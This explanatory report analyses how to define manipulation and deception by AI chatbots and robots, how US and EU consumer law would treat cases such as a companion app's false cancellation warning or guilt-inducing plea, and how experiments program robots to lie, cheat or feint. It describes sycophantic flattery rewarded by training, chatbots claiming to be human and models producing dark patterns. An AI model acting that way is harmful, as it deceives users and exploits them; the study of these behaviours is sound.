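Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a companion app's training rewards long conversations, the diagram has a path from the app's message, through the user's decision to stay, to the app's reward. This shows that manipulating the user would increase the reward, but not that the app manipulates anyone, because it may have had too little data or training to learn to do so.

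Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they don't excuse its designers. Under one test they discuss, borrowed from criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. It is easy to show that a chatbot could have written something else, but much harder to show what it foresaw, because its picture of the world is implicit in its trained parameters.

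A companion app might write "Please stay" for different reasons. The model may be repeating a line from novels in its training data. Training may have reinforced the line because people rated affectionate replies more highly. Or the model may have predicted, during that conversation, that a plea would keep this user online. The transcript would be the same in each case. Researchers could retrain the model so that affectionate replies and long conversations are no longer rewarded, and see whether the pleas stop. If they did, imitation alone would be a less likely explanation, but the test wouldn't show whether the model had been repeating a reinforced response or selecting a plea for its predicted effect on the user.

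Leaving intent out of the definition also has a drawback. Systems often try random options while they learn, so one might accidentally influence somebody in a covert and harmful way a single time. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is too lax.

Covertness and harm are also hard to establish. Users may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers must compare what happened to a user with what would have happened without the system, but people change anyway, and "without the system" might mean using a rival product or none at all. Someone must also decide which changes are bad, because some systems are supposed to change what users believe, such as a program that chooses the order of maths exercises for students.

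*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes looking for intent outside the model, in the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, and the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence law. This seems the most practical approach for consumer products, since a firm's business plan is easier to read than a model's internal workings. It is harder to apply when a system acts independently of its designers, and unplanned dark patterns do seem to occur. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) reviewed 28 studies and found that chatbots behave in ways that resemble dark patterns even when no designer meant any harm. In one of the studies, language models built websites from neutral instructions, and every site contained at least one deceptive design. Zinke-Wehlmann did the review alone, so nobody else checked how he classified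 the studies.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat manipulation as a subset of persuasion, by which they mean any influence on beliefs or actions that a person can, at least in theory, resist. A chatbot's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

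- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to damage her independence in making decisions, or the quality of those decisions.

Under these conditions, manipulation need not be intended or hidden. It can bypass a person's reason without her noticing, or counter it by stirring up feelings she is well aware of. Even a factual argument can be manipulative. If a chatbot argues in technical terms that the user can't follow, El-Sayed and colleagues regard this as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

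Process harm is damage to someone's reasoning, and outcome harm is damage that results from what that person then believes or does. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot would cause only outcome harm if it gave a man sound arguments for a healthier diet and he developed an eating disorder as a result. A fitness coach would cause only process harm by shaming a client into exercise that does her a lot of good.

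Developers have a practical reason to examine the process by which a chatbot influences users. They can inspect its messages before release, but they can't know who will read them. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure harm in both the process and the outcome, whereas the EU's AI Act is concerned mainly with significant harm in the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm because it tries to subvert a person's reasoning. This is less convincing when the attempt fails. A user who laughs at a chatbot's guilt trip and logs off can complain of disrespect, but it is hard to see how her reasoning was harmed.

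The three conditions also leave some cases open. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which may give smokers no new information but don't clearly manipulate them. Whether such pictures meet the third condition depends on whether fear makes a smoker's decision worse. Fear may instead improve the decision, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can be part of good reasoning.

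### Is deception a kind of manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues agree with Google DeepMind's researchers that deception is a special case of manipulation. Someone can manipulate without causing a false belief, as Mike did, so manipulation looks like the broader category.

Whether every deception counts as manipulation depends on the definition used. For El-Sayed and colleagues, manipulation includes changing beliefs by misrepresenting information, so a successful lie will almost always qualify. Tarsney limits manipulation to changes in behaviour. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a kettle's designer was Danish, but she would have bought the kettle anyway, then on his definition the chatbot has deceived her but not manipulated her. On the hidden-influence view, manipulators must hide their aims or methods. Klenk notes that every manipulation would then involve deception in a broad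 sense.

In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2018) challenges the assumption that intentionally causing false beliefs is what sets deception apart, arguing that some manipulations cause false beliefs without being deceptive. A possible example is a chatbot that keeps a customer talking until she is so tired that she miscalculates the price herself.

The DeepMind view works best if deception has to be deliberate, as Akbulut and colleagues define it. If causing a false belief is enough, as Sharkey and Sharkey hold, then a chatbot that invents a shop's opening hours deceives its user, but calling this manipulation would make the word much broader than its usual meaning. It seems better to treat deception and manipulation as separate wrongs that often overlap.

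### Five messages

The table applies the definitions to five invented messages:

- **Promotion.** The shop's chatbot truthfully recommends the sponsored kettle without mentioning the payment.
- **Labelled promotion.** The reply is the same, but a label says that the maker paid for it, and the customer reads the label.
- **Plea.** A user says goodnight to a companion app, and it answers, "Please stay. I hate being alone."
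- **Flattery.** A general chatbot tells Tom that his weak plan for a café is brilliant. Tom is delighted.
- **Claim to be human.** A customer asks whether she is talking to a person, and the shop's chatbot says that it is a woman called Sophie.

| Message | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Intention to cause a mistake | Indifference to reasons | Away from choices the user would endorse | Biases or misrepresentation that damage a decision |
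|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Yes, if trust in advice counts as a weakness | Only if the shop wanted her to think the advice impartial | Yes, if the shop used these facts only because they sell | Only if she would have chosen better without it | Probably, since it passes for impartial advice |
| Labelled promotion | No | Probably not | Yes, if only the label has changed | Only if she would have chosen better without it | Probably not |
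| Plea | No, if the user sees what it is doing | Yes if a designer scripted it, doubtful if training produced it | Yes, if the firm kept it because people stay | Yes, if the user would rather have gone to bed | Yes |
| Flattery | Yes, if Tom doesn't know that the praise is automatic | No, unless someone wanted him misled | Yes, if the system praises whatever pleases | Only if he acts on it and would regret it | Borderline |
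| Claim to be human | Yes, if it affects what she decides | Yes if scripted, doubtful if the model made it up | Yes, if it is there to win her over | Only if it leads her to a worse choice | Yes, if it affects how she decides |

The label affects whether the chatbot counts as manipulative only under definitions that require hidden influence or false impressions. Under Klenk's definition, it still manipulates because the shop is still using whatever sells. Under Tarsney's, it still manipulates if the customer ends up with a worse kettle, even after reading the label. A label would do even less about the plea, because the user already knows that a chatbot wrote it and feels guilty anyway. Klenk makes a similar point about design: a disclaimer can remedy hidden influence while leaving other kinds of manipulation in place.

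The verdicts on the plea and the claim to be human differ depending on intent. Two users could read the same words, and on Noggle's account only the one whose app was scripted with them would be manipulated. That seems hard to defend to the other user. Intent does matter for blame, because a firm that wrote the line has done something worse than a firm that failed to notice it, at least until someone complains and the second firm learns of it.

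Tarsney's definition is the least likely to count a chatbot's claim to be human as manipulation. If the customer gets good advice from "Sophie" and buys what she needs, the chatbot has deceived her about what it is but hasn't manipulated her. Many customers would still object, and his separate definition of deception covers their complaint. This is another reason not to use one word for both deception and manipulation.

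### Flattery that pleases

Tom's case is the hardest to classify. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's views, whether or not those views are correct. Praising a weak plan is closely related. Developers train many chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement and confidence, so the training can reward both even if nobody wants Tom to open a bad café.

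El-Sayed and colleagues class flattery and sycophancy, along with politeness, as features that build trust and rapport, not as manipulative strategies like threats and fearmongering. Rapport can make people more open to both good and bad arguments. They still see some risk of process harm in rapport, because a chatbot that seems to like someone may give a false impression of having feelings. A chatbot can also flatter by omission. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user doubts that humans cause climate change, and then shows him less information that might contradict him.

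Users also contribute to this. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" to influence so ordinary and convenient that people easily live with it. Tom may half know that the chatbot praises everyone and prefer not to think about it. Narwane and colleagues suggest adding friction to such conversations, for example with tools that make users more aware of what is happening. Pleasant illusions aren't always harmful, though. One study in Zinke-Wehlmann's review compares some effects of chatbots to placebos, which can help people who believe in them.

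Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Tom might say that he wants encouragement with his poems and blunt criticism of anything involving his savings. He would then have agreed to praise for his poems, but praise for the café would go against his instructions, even if he enjoyed it. He might not find that out until he had signed the lease.

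## Where does consumer law draw the line?

Regulators usually don't need to define manipulation. Under most consumer law, they ask whether a seller's conduct would change customers' decisions, and sometimes how much harm this would do. These effects are easier to establish than a chatbot's intentions, but the test excludes some messages that most philosophers would call manipulative.

Suppose Ruth and Hugo each pay $20 a month for the same companion app, and both try to cancel. The app tells Ruth, "If you cancel, everything we've talked about is gone tonight." This is false, because the company keeps conversations for a year after a customer cancels. The app tells Hugo, "Please don't go. I hate being alone." Each stays three more months and pays another $60.

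### Deception under US law

US law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set three conditions:

- The seller says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

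The warning to Ruth probably meets all three conditions. It is a false statement about the service, a reasonable customer has no easy way to check it, and the FTC presumes explicit claims are material. The agency needs to show only that the warning was likely to mislead, not that Ruth believed it. The company also can't excuse itself by saying a language model made up the line, because the FTC's guidance on chatbots covers firms that steer people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not". In these respects the legal test is broader than Carson's definition, which requires intent, and Sharkey and Sharkey's, which requires an actual false belief.

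Hugo has a weaker case. The company would argue that no reasonable customer thinks an app gets lonely, and the FTC doesn't hold sellers responsible for every misunderstanding. The agency quotes the example of Danish pastry, which bakers may call Danish even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark. But if a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. A firm that advertised its companions to recently bereaved people might therefore find it harder to defend the plea. A small-print disclaimer that the characters are fictional might not help, because the FTC holds that disclaimers may fail to correct a misleading message.

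All this assumes that the plea misleads someone. If Hugo knows that the app feels nothing but pays out of guilt anyway, the deception test doesn't help him.

The shop whose chatbot recommended a kettle without disclosing that the maker had paid probably deceived customers under US law, even though everything the chatbot said was true. Leaving out useful information isn't always deceptive, but the FTC's chatbot guidance says people should know if an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The FTC (2016) also applies the deception test to advertisements that look like something else.

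### Unfairness under US law

A practice can be unfair even if nobody says anything false. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into law in 1994. According to a later FTC account, Congress acted after the agency had used its unfairness power too broadly in the 1970s, and the agency then almost entirely avoided using it in the 1990s.

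Hugo's guilt would not normally count as a substantial injury, because the FTC looks mainly for financial loss or risks to health and safety. The $60 he paid might count, since a small harm to many people can be substantial. If 100,000 customers each paid $60 for the same reason, the company would have collected $6 million. The company could argue that customers enjoy affectionate characters, but it could keep the affection and remove only the plea at cancellation.

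The company's best defence is that Hugo could have avoided the loss by pressing "cancel" again. The FTC's statement cites cases of much stronger pressure. One firm's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers bought services or parts. A dance school's salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until she had signed a contract. Unlike the company, these firms took away the customer's alternative, which is closer to coercion.

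The chatbot guidance helps Hugo more. It says manipulation can be deceptive or unfair "when it causes people to take actions contrary to their intended goals", and he had intended to cancel. But the guidance is a post by the agency's staff, not a binding rule. He would probably need something more, such as a hidden cancel button or a plea that appeared every time he tried to leave.

### The EU's average and vulnerable consumers

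Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is generally unlawful if it is misleading, aggressive or otherwise below the standard of care expected of a trader, and if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. The practice does not have to cause significant harm.

EU consumer law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A judge decides how such a person would typically react and doesn't need a survey. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this person's decisions. That makes the standard somewhat more realistic for chatbots, whose users may trust them too readily.

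According to the directive's preamble, courts should also consider "social, cultural and linguistic factors". German and Spanish judges may therefore reach different conclusions about how consumers would understand the same message. This allowance for cultural differences is not evidence that consumers in one country are easier to manipulate than those in another.

Some practices are likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the judge considers the average member of that group instead of the average consumer. For example, a chatbot in a children's game might say that its puppy will starve unless the player buys a €2 bag of food. Few adults would pay, but an average seven-year-old might, and the game's maker should have known that.

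Under the directive, Ruth has a strong case because the warning was misleading. Hugo could argue that the plea was aggressive because it used "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A judge would have to accept that a companion app has such power over a man who has grown fond of it. That is plausible, but a single sad sentence may not be enough to count as undue influence.

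### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a few uses of AI. Two of the bans concern manipulation, and both cover companies that sell an AI system and those that use one. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only if a system meets all four of its conditions.

The Act's ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The false warning to Ruth might qualify as deceptive if someone wrote it into the app. If the model generated it without such an instruction, it is harder to show that the deception was purposeful, although the Act's preamble says that nobody needs to have intended significant harm.

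The technique must aim to **materially distort behaviour**, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove the firm's intent at this step. Ruth had false information about what she would lose when she was deciding whether to cancel.

The person must take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Without the warning, Ruth would have cancelled in March. In a real case, a regulator might test this by comparing customers who saw the warning with similar customers who didn't.

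**Significant harm.** The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person who makes it or to someone else. The preamble mentions important effects on physical or psychological health and on financial interests, and says that harm may build up over time. Ruth's $60 almost certainly isn't enough. The total across all customers might be, because the article also mentions harm to groups, but applying the ban to small individual losses would leave the word "significant" with little effect.

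The second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but does not require a deceptive or subliminal technique. It may be more useful to Ben, the man in debt whose companion app sends him falsely urgent messages. If the app targets him because he is desperate for money, and he spends his rent money, both the exploitation and the harm are easier to show.

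The article does not name national culture as a vulnerability. The preamble lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of those whose situation may expose them to exploitation. It includes minorities because of their position in society, so a user would not count as vulnerable merely because she came from Japan or Brazil. The article doesn't name loneliness either, although a lawyer could argue that severe isolation is a specific social situation.

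### What each test misses

The table applies the four sets of rules to Ruth, Hugo and three other users. Nina uses the free version of the companion app, and its plea keeps her up an hour later than she wanted. Tom, whose chatbot praised his bad plan for a café, loses his savings.

| Case | FTC deception | FTC unfairness | EU directive | AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle buyer: undisclosed payment | Probably | Doubtful, unless the kettle is worse or dearer | Yes, if it is likely to affect her choice | No significant harm |
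| Ruth: false warning | Yes | Possibly, if many customers pay | Yes | No significant harm |
| Hugo: plea | Only if reasonable customers would believe it | Doubtful, since he could still cancel | Possibly, as undue influence | No significant harm |
| Nina: plea, no payment | Probably not | No | Doubtful, since she bought nothing | No, unless the lost sleep adds up |
| Tom: flattery | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful | Serious harm, but perhaps no purposeful technique |

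Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the app manipulates Hugo and Nina and causes them process harm, but Article 5 covers neither case. By contrast, Tom suffers serious outcome harm, but the firm may never have meant to use a manipulative technique on him.

The harm threshold is easier to defend for Article 5 than for consumer law as a whole. A company that breaks the article can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives this maximum for the article's newest bans. It seems reasonable to reserve such a penalty for serious harm if another law deals with smaller losses, as the directive does with Ruth's $60. But no such law covers Nina's case. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for EU law to protect people from all unfair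 commercial practices "regardless of the harm they may cause". That would help Nina only if keeping a free user online counted as a commercial practice that affects a consumer's decision.

### European rules in December 2026

The European Commission published guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025, but they don't bind the courts. The EU amended the Act in 2026, adding bans on AI-generated sexual imagery of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). They don't cover the kind of manipulation that Hugo and Nina experienced.

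A more relevant change, the Digital Fairness Act, is still only a proposal. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and it would replace the 2005 directive and carry over its substance (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Its Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a consumer decision, which *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats as a clarification of existing law. Together, the two provisions would give Nina a much better case.

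The proposal would also widen the definition of vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Ben's debts might qualify, but the list still doesn't include national culture. A separate rule would restrict harmful personalised prices when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to check this, so a firm could avoid the rule by not finding out whether its customers are minors or vulnerable.

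Other provisions would let consumers reach a human in customer service and switch off addictive features such as persistent prompts, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet agreed on any of this. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

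### US rules and cases in December 2026

Several US states have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's, which has applied since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, has similar aims, with extra protection for minors. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the California law also lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator, and lists Connecticut's SB 5 as a further constraint on these companies.

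In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test the products' effects on children and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC uses this kind of inquiry to gather information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law. The "FTC complaint" in Mills's title is a 67-page complaint about Replika that campaign groups sent to the agency, not a case brought by the FTC.

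The FTC has acted against false claims about AI products. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service. Both cases concerned companies' claims about their products, which are easier to check against the facts than a chatbot's emotional appeal to one user.

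The FTC has also proposed to use the deception test against companies that change their models' answers to comply with certain state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. If the FTC adopts this policy, some firms may face conflicting demands from state and federal regulators.

On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the owner of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, asking that any sale protect children and users' private conversations. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states' investigation had found "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The filing reserves the states' right to challenge a sale, but it is not a ruling that the chatbots deceived or manipulated anyone.

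## How do researchers test the effects of robot deception?

Liability under consumer law often depends on whether a misleading message would change what people do. To test whether a robot's deception has that effect, researchers usually have to program a robot to lie, cheat or pretend, and then compare people's reactions with reactions to an honest version.

### Sixteen studies out of 439 records

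Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, collected these experiments in a systematic review, which means that they searched for studies and selected them by stated rules. They looked in two large databases for English-language papers that mention deception together with "robot" or "robotic", from any year up to early 2024. A study qualified only if:

- its researchers had deliberately programmed the robot to deceive, and described its behaviour as deceptive
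- it measured the effect on people's thoughts, feelings or behaviour
- it measured this in the people the robot had deceived, which rules out vignettes about somebody else.

The search produced 439 records, of which 148 were duplicates. The reviewers screened the remaining 291, assessed 70 papers in detail and kept 16, published between 2010 and 2023.

The reviewers count 2,663 participants across the 16 studies, but most of them come from one study, and half of the studies had fewer than 50 participants. *Using Justifications to Mitigate Loss in Human Trust* (Rosero, 2023), a three-page conference paper, accounts for 1,565 participants, or 59%. The reviewers found no specific statistical tests in it. They say its participants judged how robots justified their behaviour in moral dilemmas, so it isn't clear that a robot deceived them. The total of 2,663 also seems to be wrong, because the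 sample sizes in the review's own table add up to 2,834. The difference disappears if the reviewers counted only 12 of the 183 people they list for a paper on deceptive movement.

### How a laboratory robot deceives

Researchers have used five main methods. The table gives an example of each from the review.

| Method | What the robot did | Participants | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken lie | A robot referee secretly favoured whoever had lost most when it announced the winner of a close round | 24 | Players struggled to tell honest games from rigged ones |
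| Cheating | A robot changed its hand in rock-paper-scissors after seeing the player's | 73 | Players found it more engaging than a fair robot |
| False emotional display | An exercise robot said it was pleased and excited to work with people | 213, in two studies | People did more repetitions than with a robot that made no small talk |
| Concealed ability | A robot moved slowly, then suddenly much faster | 20 | People felt outwitted |
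| Misleading movement | A robot in a game feinted towards the wrong target | 78 | People had more fun and thought the robot wanted to win |

The exercise result is the most relevant to consumer products because people changed their behavior, not just their ratings of the robot. However, the comparison robot was unsociable as well as honest, so people may have exercised more because the other robot was friendly, whether or not they believed it was pleased. A friendly robot that claimed no feelings would have been a better comparison.

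None of the 16 studies tested a robot that secretly records its owner, as Omar's cleaner did, or one that misleads customers to sell them something. The closest was a South Korean experiment with 48 people, in which a robot said it was or wasn't okay, sometimes in a tone of voice that contradicted its words, and the researchers measured donations for it. Esposito and colleagues note that researchers have studied lies and misleading signals much more than omission and concealment.

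### Movement that misleads

A robot can also mislead people about what it will do next. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) studied a robot that reaches for one of two objects while an observer tries to guess which one it will choose.

On an exaggerating path, the robot first heads for the left bottle, swinging further left than it would need to in order to reach it, and turns towards the right bottle only near the end. On a switching path, it veers left, then right, then left again as it moves forward, before finishing on the right. On an ambiguous path, it moves straight ahead, equally far from both bottles, and turns towards one of them only at the last moment.

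To plan these paths, the researchers assumed that people expect robots to move efficiently. The more effort the robot would have wasted so far if it were reaching for a particular bottle, the less likely an observer is to think that bottle is its goal. If both bottles seemed equally likely at the start, the model makes the probability of each proportional to *e*<sup>−*w*</sup>, where *w* is that wasted effort. For example, if the robot would have wasted nothing in reaching for the left bottle but 2 units in reaching for the right one, the weights are 1 and about 0.14. The observer should then give the right bottle a probability of 0.14/1.14, or about 12%. The exaggerating path keeps the probability of the true goal as low as possible along the whole route, while the ambiguous path keeps it near 50%.

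The researchers tested the three paths on 313 people online. Each person watched a clip that stopped at one of six points and guessed where the robot, a disc on the screen, was going. The exaggerating path deceived people best, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching one. The ambiguous path did better than the model predicted, because a surprising number of viewers thought the robot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals.

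The exaggerating path became less effective with repetition in a further experiment, in which 51 people each watched six rounds. It fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. But people learned to bet against the exaggerating robot, and by the last round the ambiguous path deceived more of them. The most effective strategy overall was to mislead people in the first round and then choose at random between honest and misleading paths, so that they went on trusting the robot's signals. If this carries over to products, deception may be harder to detect in a robot that is usually honest than in one that always misleads.

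Asking people to guess the target at the midpoint is a crude measure, because with two targets they will be right half the time by luck. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, instead asked 60 people aged 18 to 25 to move a slider towards the target they expected while a simulated robot was moving. The average distance between the slider and the true target measured each person's error, and late changes of direction measured their confusion. Over 20 rounds, a program that avoided recently used paths deceived people more than one that picked paths at random. Even a straight path to the true target misled people who had learned to expect a trick, which is a problem for Sharkey and Sharkey's claim that a false belief is enough for deception.

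### What researchers measure

Researchers most often test how deception affects trust, which they measure in several ways. Some use questionnaires such as the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which separates trust in a robot's performance (e.g. its reliability) from moral trust (e.g. in its honesty and goodwill). Others use a trust game, typically one in which a player gives some tokens to a partner, the experimenter multiplies them, and the partner decides how many to return. The number of tokens the player gives measures how much she trusts the partner when she has something to lose.

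The Godspeed questionnaire measures people's general impressions of a robot. People rate the robot on scales between opposites, such as machinelike and humanlike, and their answers give scores for qualities including likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. A few studies adapted a questionnaire about attachment to objects. Other studies recorded behaviour, such as how fast people drove, how much they donated or how many exercises they did.

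Researchers also need to know whether people noticed the deception, and the wording of the question can affect the answers. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment with a robot named Nico, they asked, "Did anything about Nico's behavior seem unusual?" In the exercise studies, they asked whether the robot was deceptive, which may make people suspect deception they hadn't noticed.

When studies measure trust after people find out that a robot lied, they capture the effect of discovering the lie. People who don't discover it have no reason to trust the robot less. A firm whose robot is never caught lying might therefore lose no trust, so high trust ratings are no evidence that a product is honest.

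Trust can also fall because a robot seems incompetent. In an Italian experiment with 37 people, a robot gave wrong suggestions in a memory card game, and participants came to see it as less reliable. They might have reacted the same way to a robot with a poor memory. To separate the effect of deception from that of apparent incompetence, researchers would need a comparison group whose robot gave the same wrong suggestions by mistake.

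### Is it a lie or a malfunction?

A rock-paper-scissors experiment at Yale compared two kinds of robot misconduct. Hart, who helped run it, reports in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that each participant played 20 rounds. In one group the robot played fairly. In another it announced false results in three rounds, and in the third it cheated by changing its hand.

Players who saw the robot change its hand usually thought it was cheating on purpose to win. Those who heard it announce a false result more often attributed this to a mistake or a flaw in its programming. The researchers also counted verbs in the players' descriptions and found that the group whose robot changed its hand used a higher ratio of active to passive verbs. They took this as a sign that these players credited the robot with a will of its own. This group also judged the robot's character more harshly.

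This suggests that people may excuse a robot's spoken lies as technical errors, which would benefit a dishonest manufacturer. But students were less forgiving of a robot called Robovie in an experiment described in Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*. Robovie misreported how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable. The lost prize may explain their reaction, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. The Robovie study isn't among the 16 in the review, perhaps because it was presented as research on moral responsibility and not on deception.

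In a Dutch experiment from 2017, a robot working on a task with a human partner made a mistake, denied it and blamed the partner. Participants then gave the robot significantly fewer tokens in a trust game and rated it as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible, but not as less intelligent or humanlike. Only 14 people took part, and they may have resented the blame more than the lie. *I think you are doing a bad job!*, by van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, describes a later experiment that can separate the effects of blame and lying. Sixty people played a game with a robot that assigned blame either correctly or incorrectly.

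A robot's lies can also damage the reputation of other robots. In *Scammed by robots*, Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) had an "Advisor" robot give players a false recommendation in the final round of a game, which made them lose all their winnings. The players thought worse of that robot and, at least temporarily, of robots in general. This partly supports Sætra's worry that deceptive machines damage trust more widely, although he was also concerned about trust between people.

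### Apologies after a lie

In 2023, Rogers, Webber and Howard studied whether an apology can repair the damage done by a robot's deception. In their driving simulation, a robotic assistant lied about police on the road. Twenty people took part in person and 341 online. According to Esposito and colleagues, 45% of the in-person participants and 31% of the online participants followed the robot's advice about speed. They also report 11% for a version without the robot, but do not make clear whether these drivers broke the speed limit or kept to it.

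After the drive, participants learned that the robot had lied. Depending on the group, it then didn't apologise, apologised without admitting the lie, admitted the lie and apologised, apologised with an explanation, or apologised with a show of emotion. An emotional apology is itself a superficial state deception if the robot feels nothing. Trust fell in every group.

Accounts differ on which apology worked best. Esposito and colleagues' review reports that online participants who heard "sorry" without an admission trusted the robot least. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, announced that this apology repaired trust better than the others, although none repaired it fully. The reviewers may have misread the result, because their table lists a significantly lower "trust change" for this group, which could mean that trust fell less. If Georgia Tech's account is right, it fits the finding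 that people often mistake false statements for malfunctions. A vague apology lets people keep thinking the robot malfunctioned, which gives its maker a reason not to admit more.

Most research on repairing trust in robots deals with honest errors. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier findings that an apology with an explanation is among the most effective responses, but that a robot that promises to improve and then fails again loses more trust than one that says nothing. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that measured trust before and after a scripted failure, and again after an apology. The apology improved people's feelings about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites experiments in which apologies, denials, promises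 and explanations all failed to fully restore trust, although the robot kept making mistakes and may not have given people time to regain it.

These results may not apply to lies. After an error, an explanation can help people judge whether the robot will perform better next time, but a lie gives them a reason to doubt the explanation itself.

A robot could also try to justify what it did by naming the value it was trying to uphold. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in which justifications softened moral disapproval and restored some trust, more effectively than mere explanations did. The experiments dealt with conflicts between moral norms, so a justification might help a robot that lied to avoid frightening someone, but it probably wouldn't help one that lied because a shop was paying it.

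In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose preventing some of the damage by building robots that show apparently involuntary signs when they lie, as a nervous person might. They haven't tested this yet. As they acknowledge, many supposed signs of human lying are unreliable, so users could easily miss them. A manufacturer that wanted its robot to be honest could also design it not to lie.

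### False praise for older adults

Deception might be easier to defend if it helps the person deceived. In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) tested this kind of deception with 34 older adults (average age 69). Participants sorted pills into weekly boxes while also taking a memory test. At random moments, a recording played a list of letters and stopped without warning, and participants had to name the third letter from the end. Each person answered ten of these questions per session.

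A small humanoid robot responded to each answer with a happy or a disappointed gesture. Its gestures were always accurate for half the participants, but for the others it began to respond happily to wrong answers once they had made more than two mistakes. It did this about twice per person on average. In a separate session, a screen that turned green or red replaced the robot.

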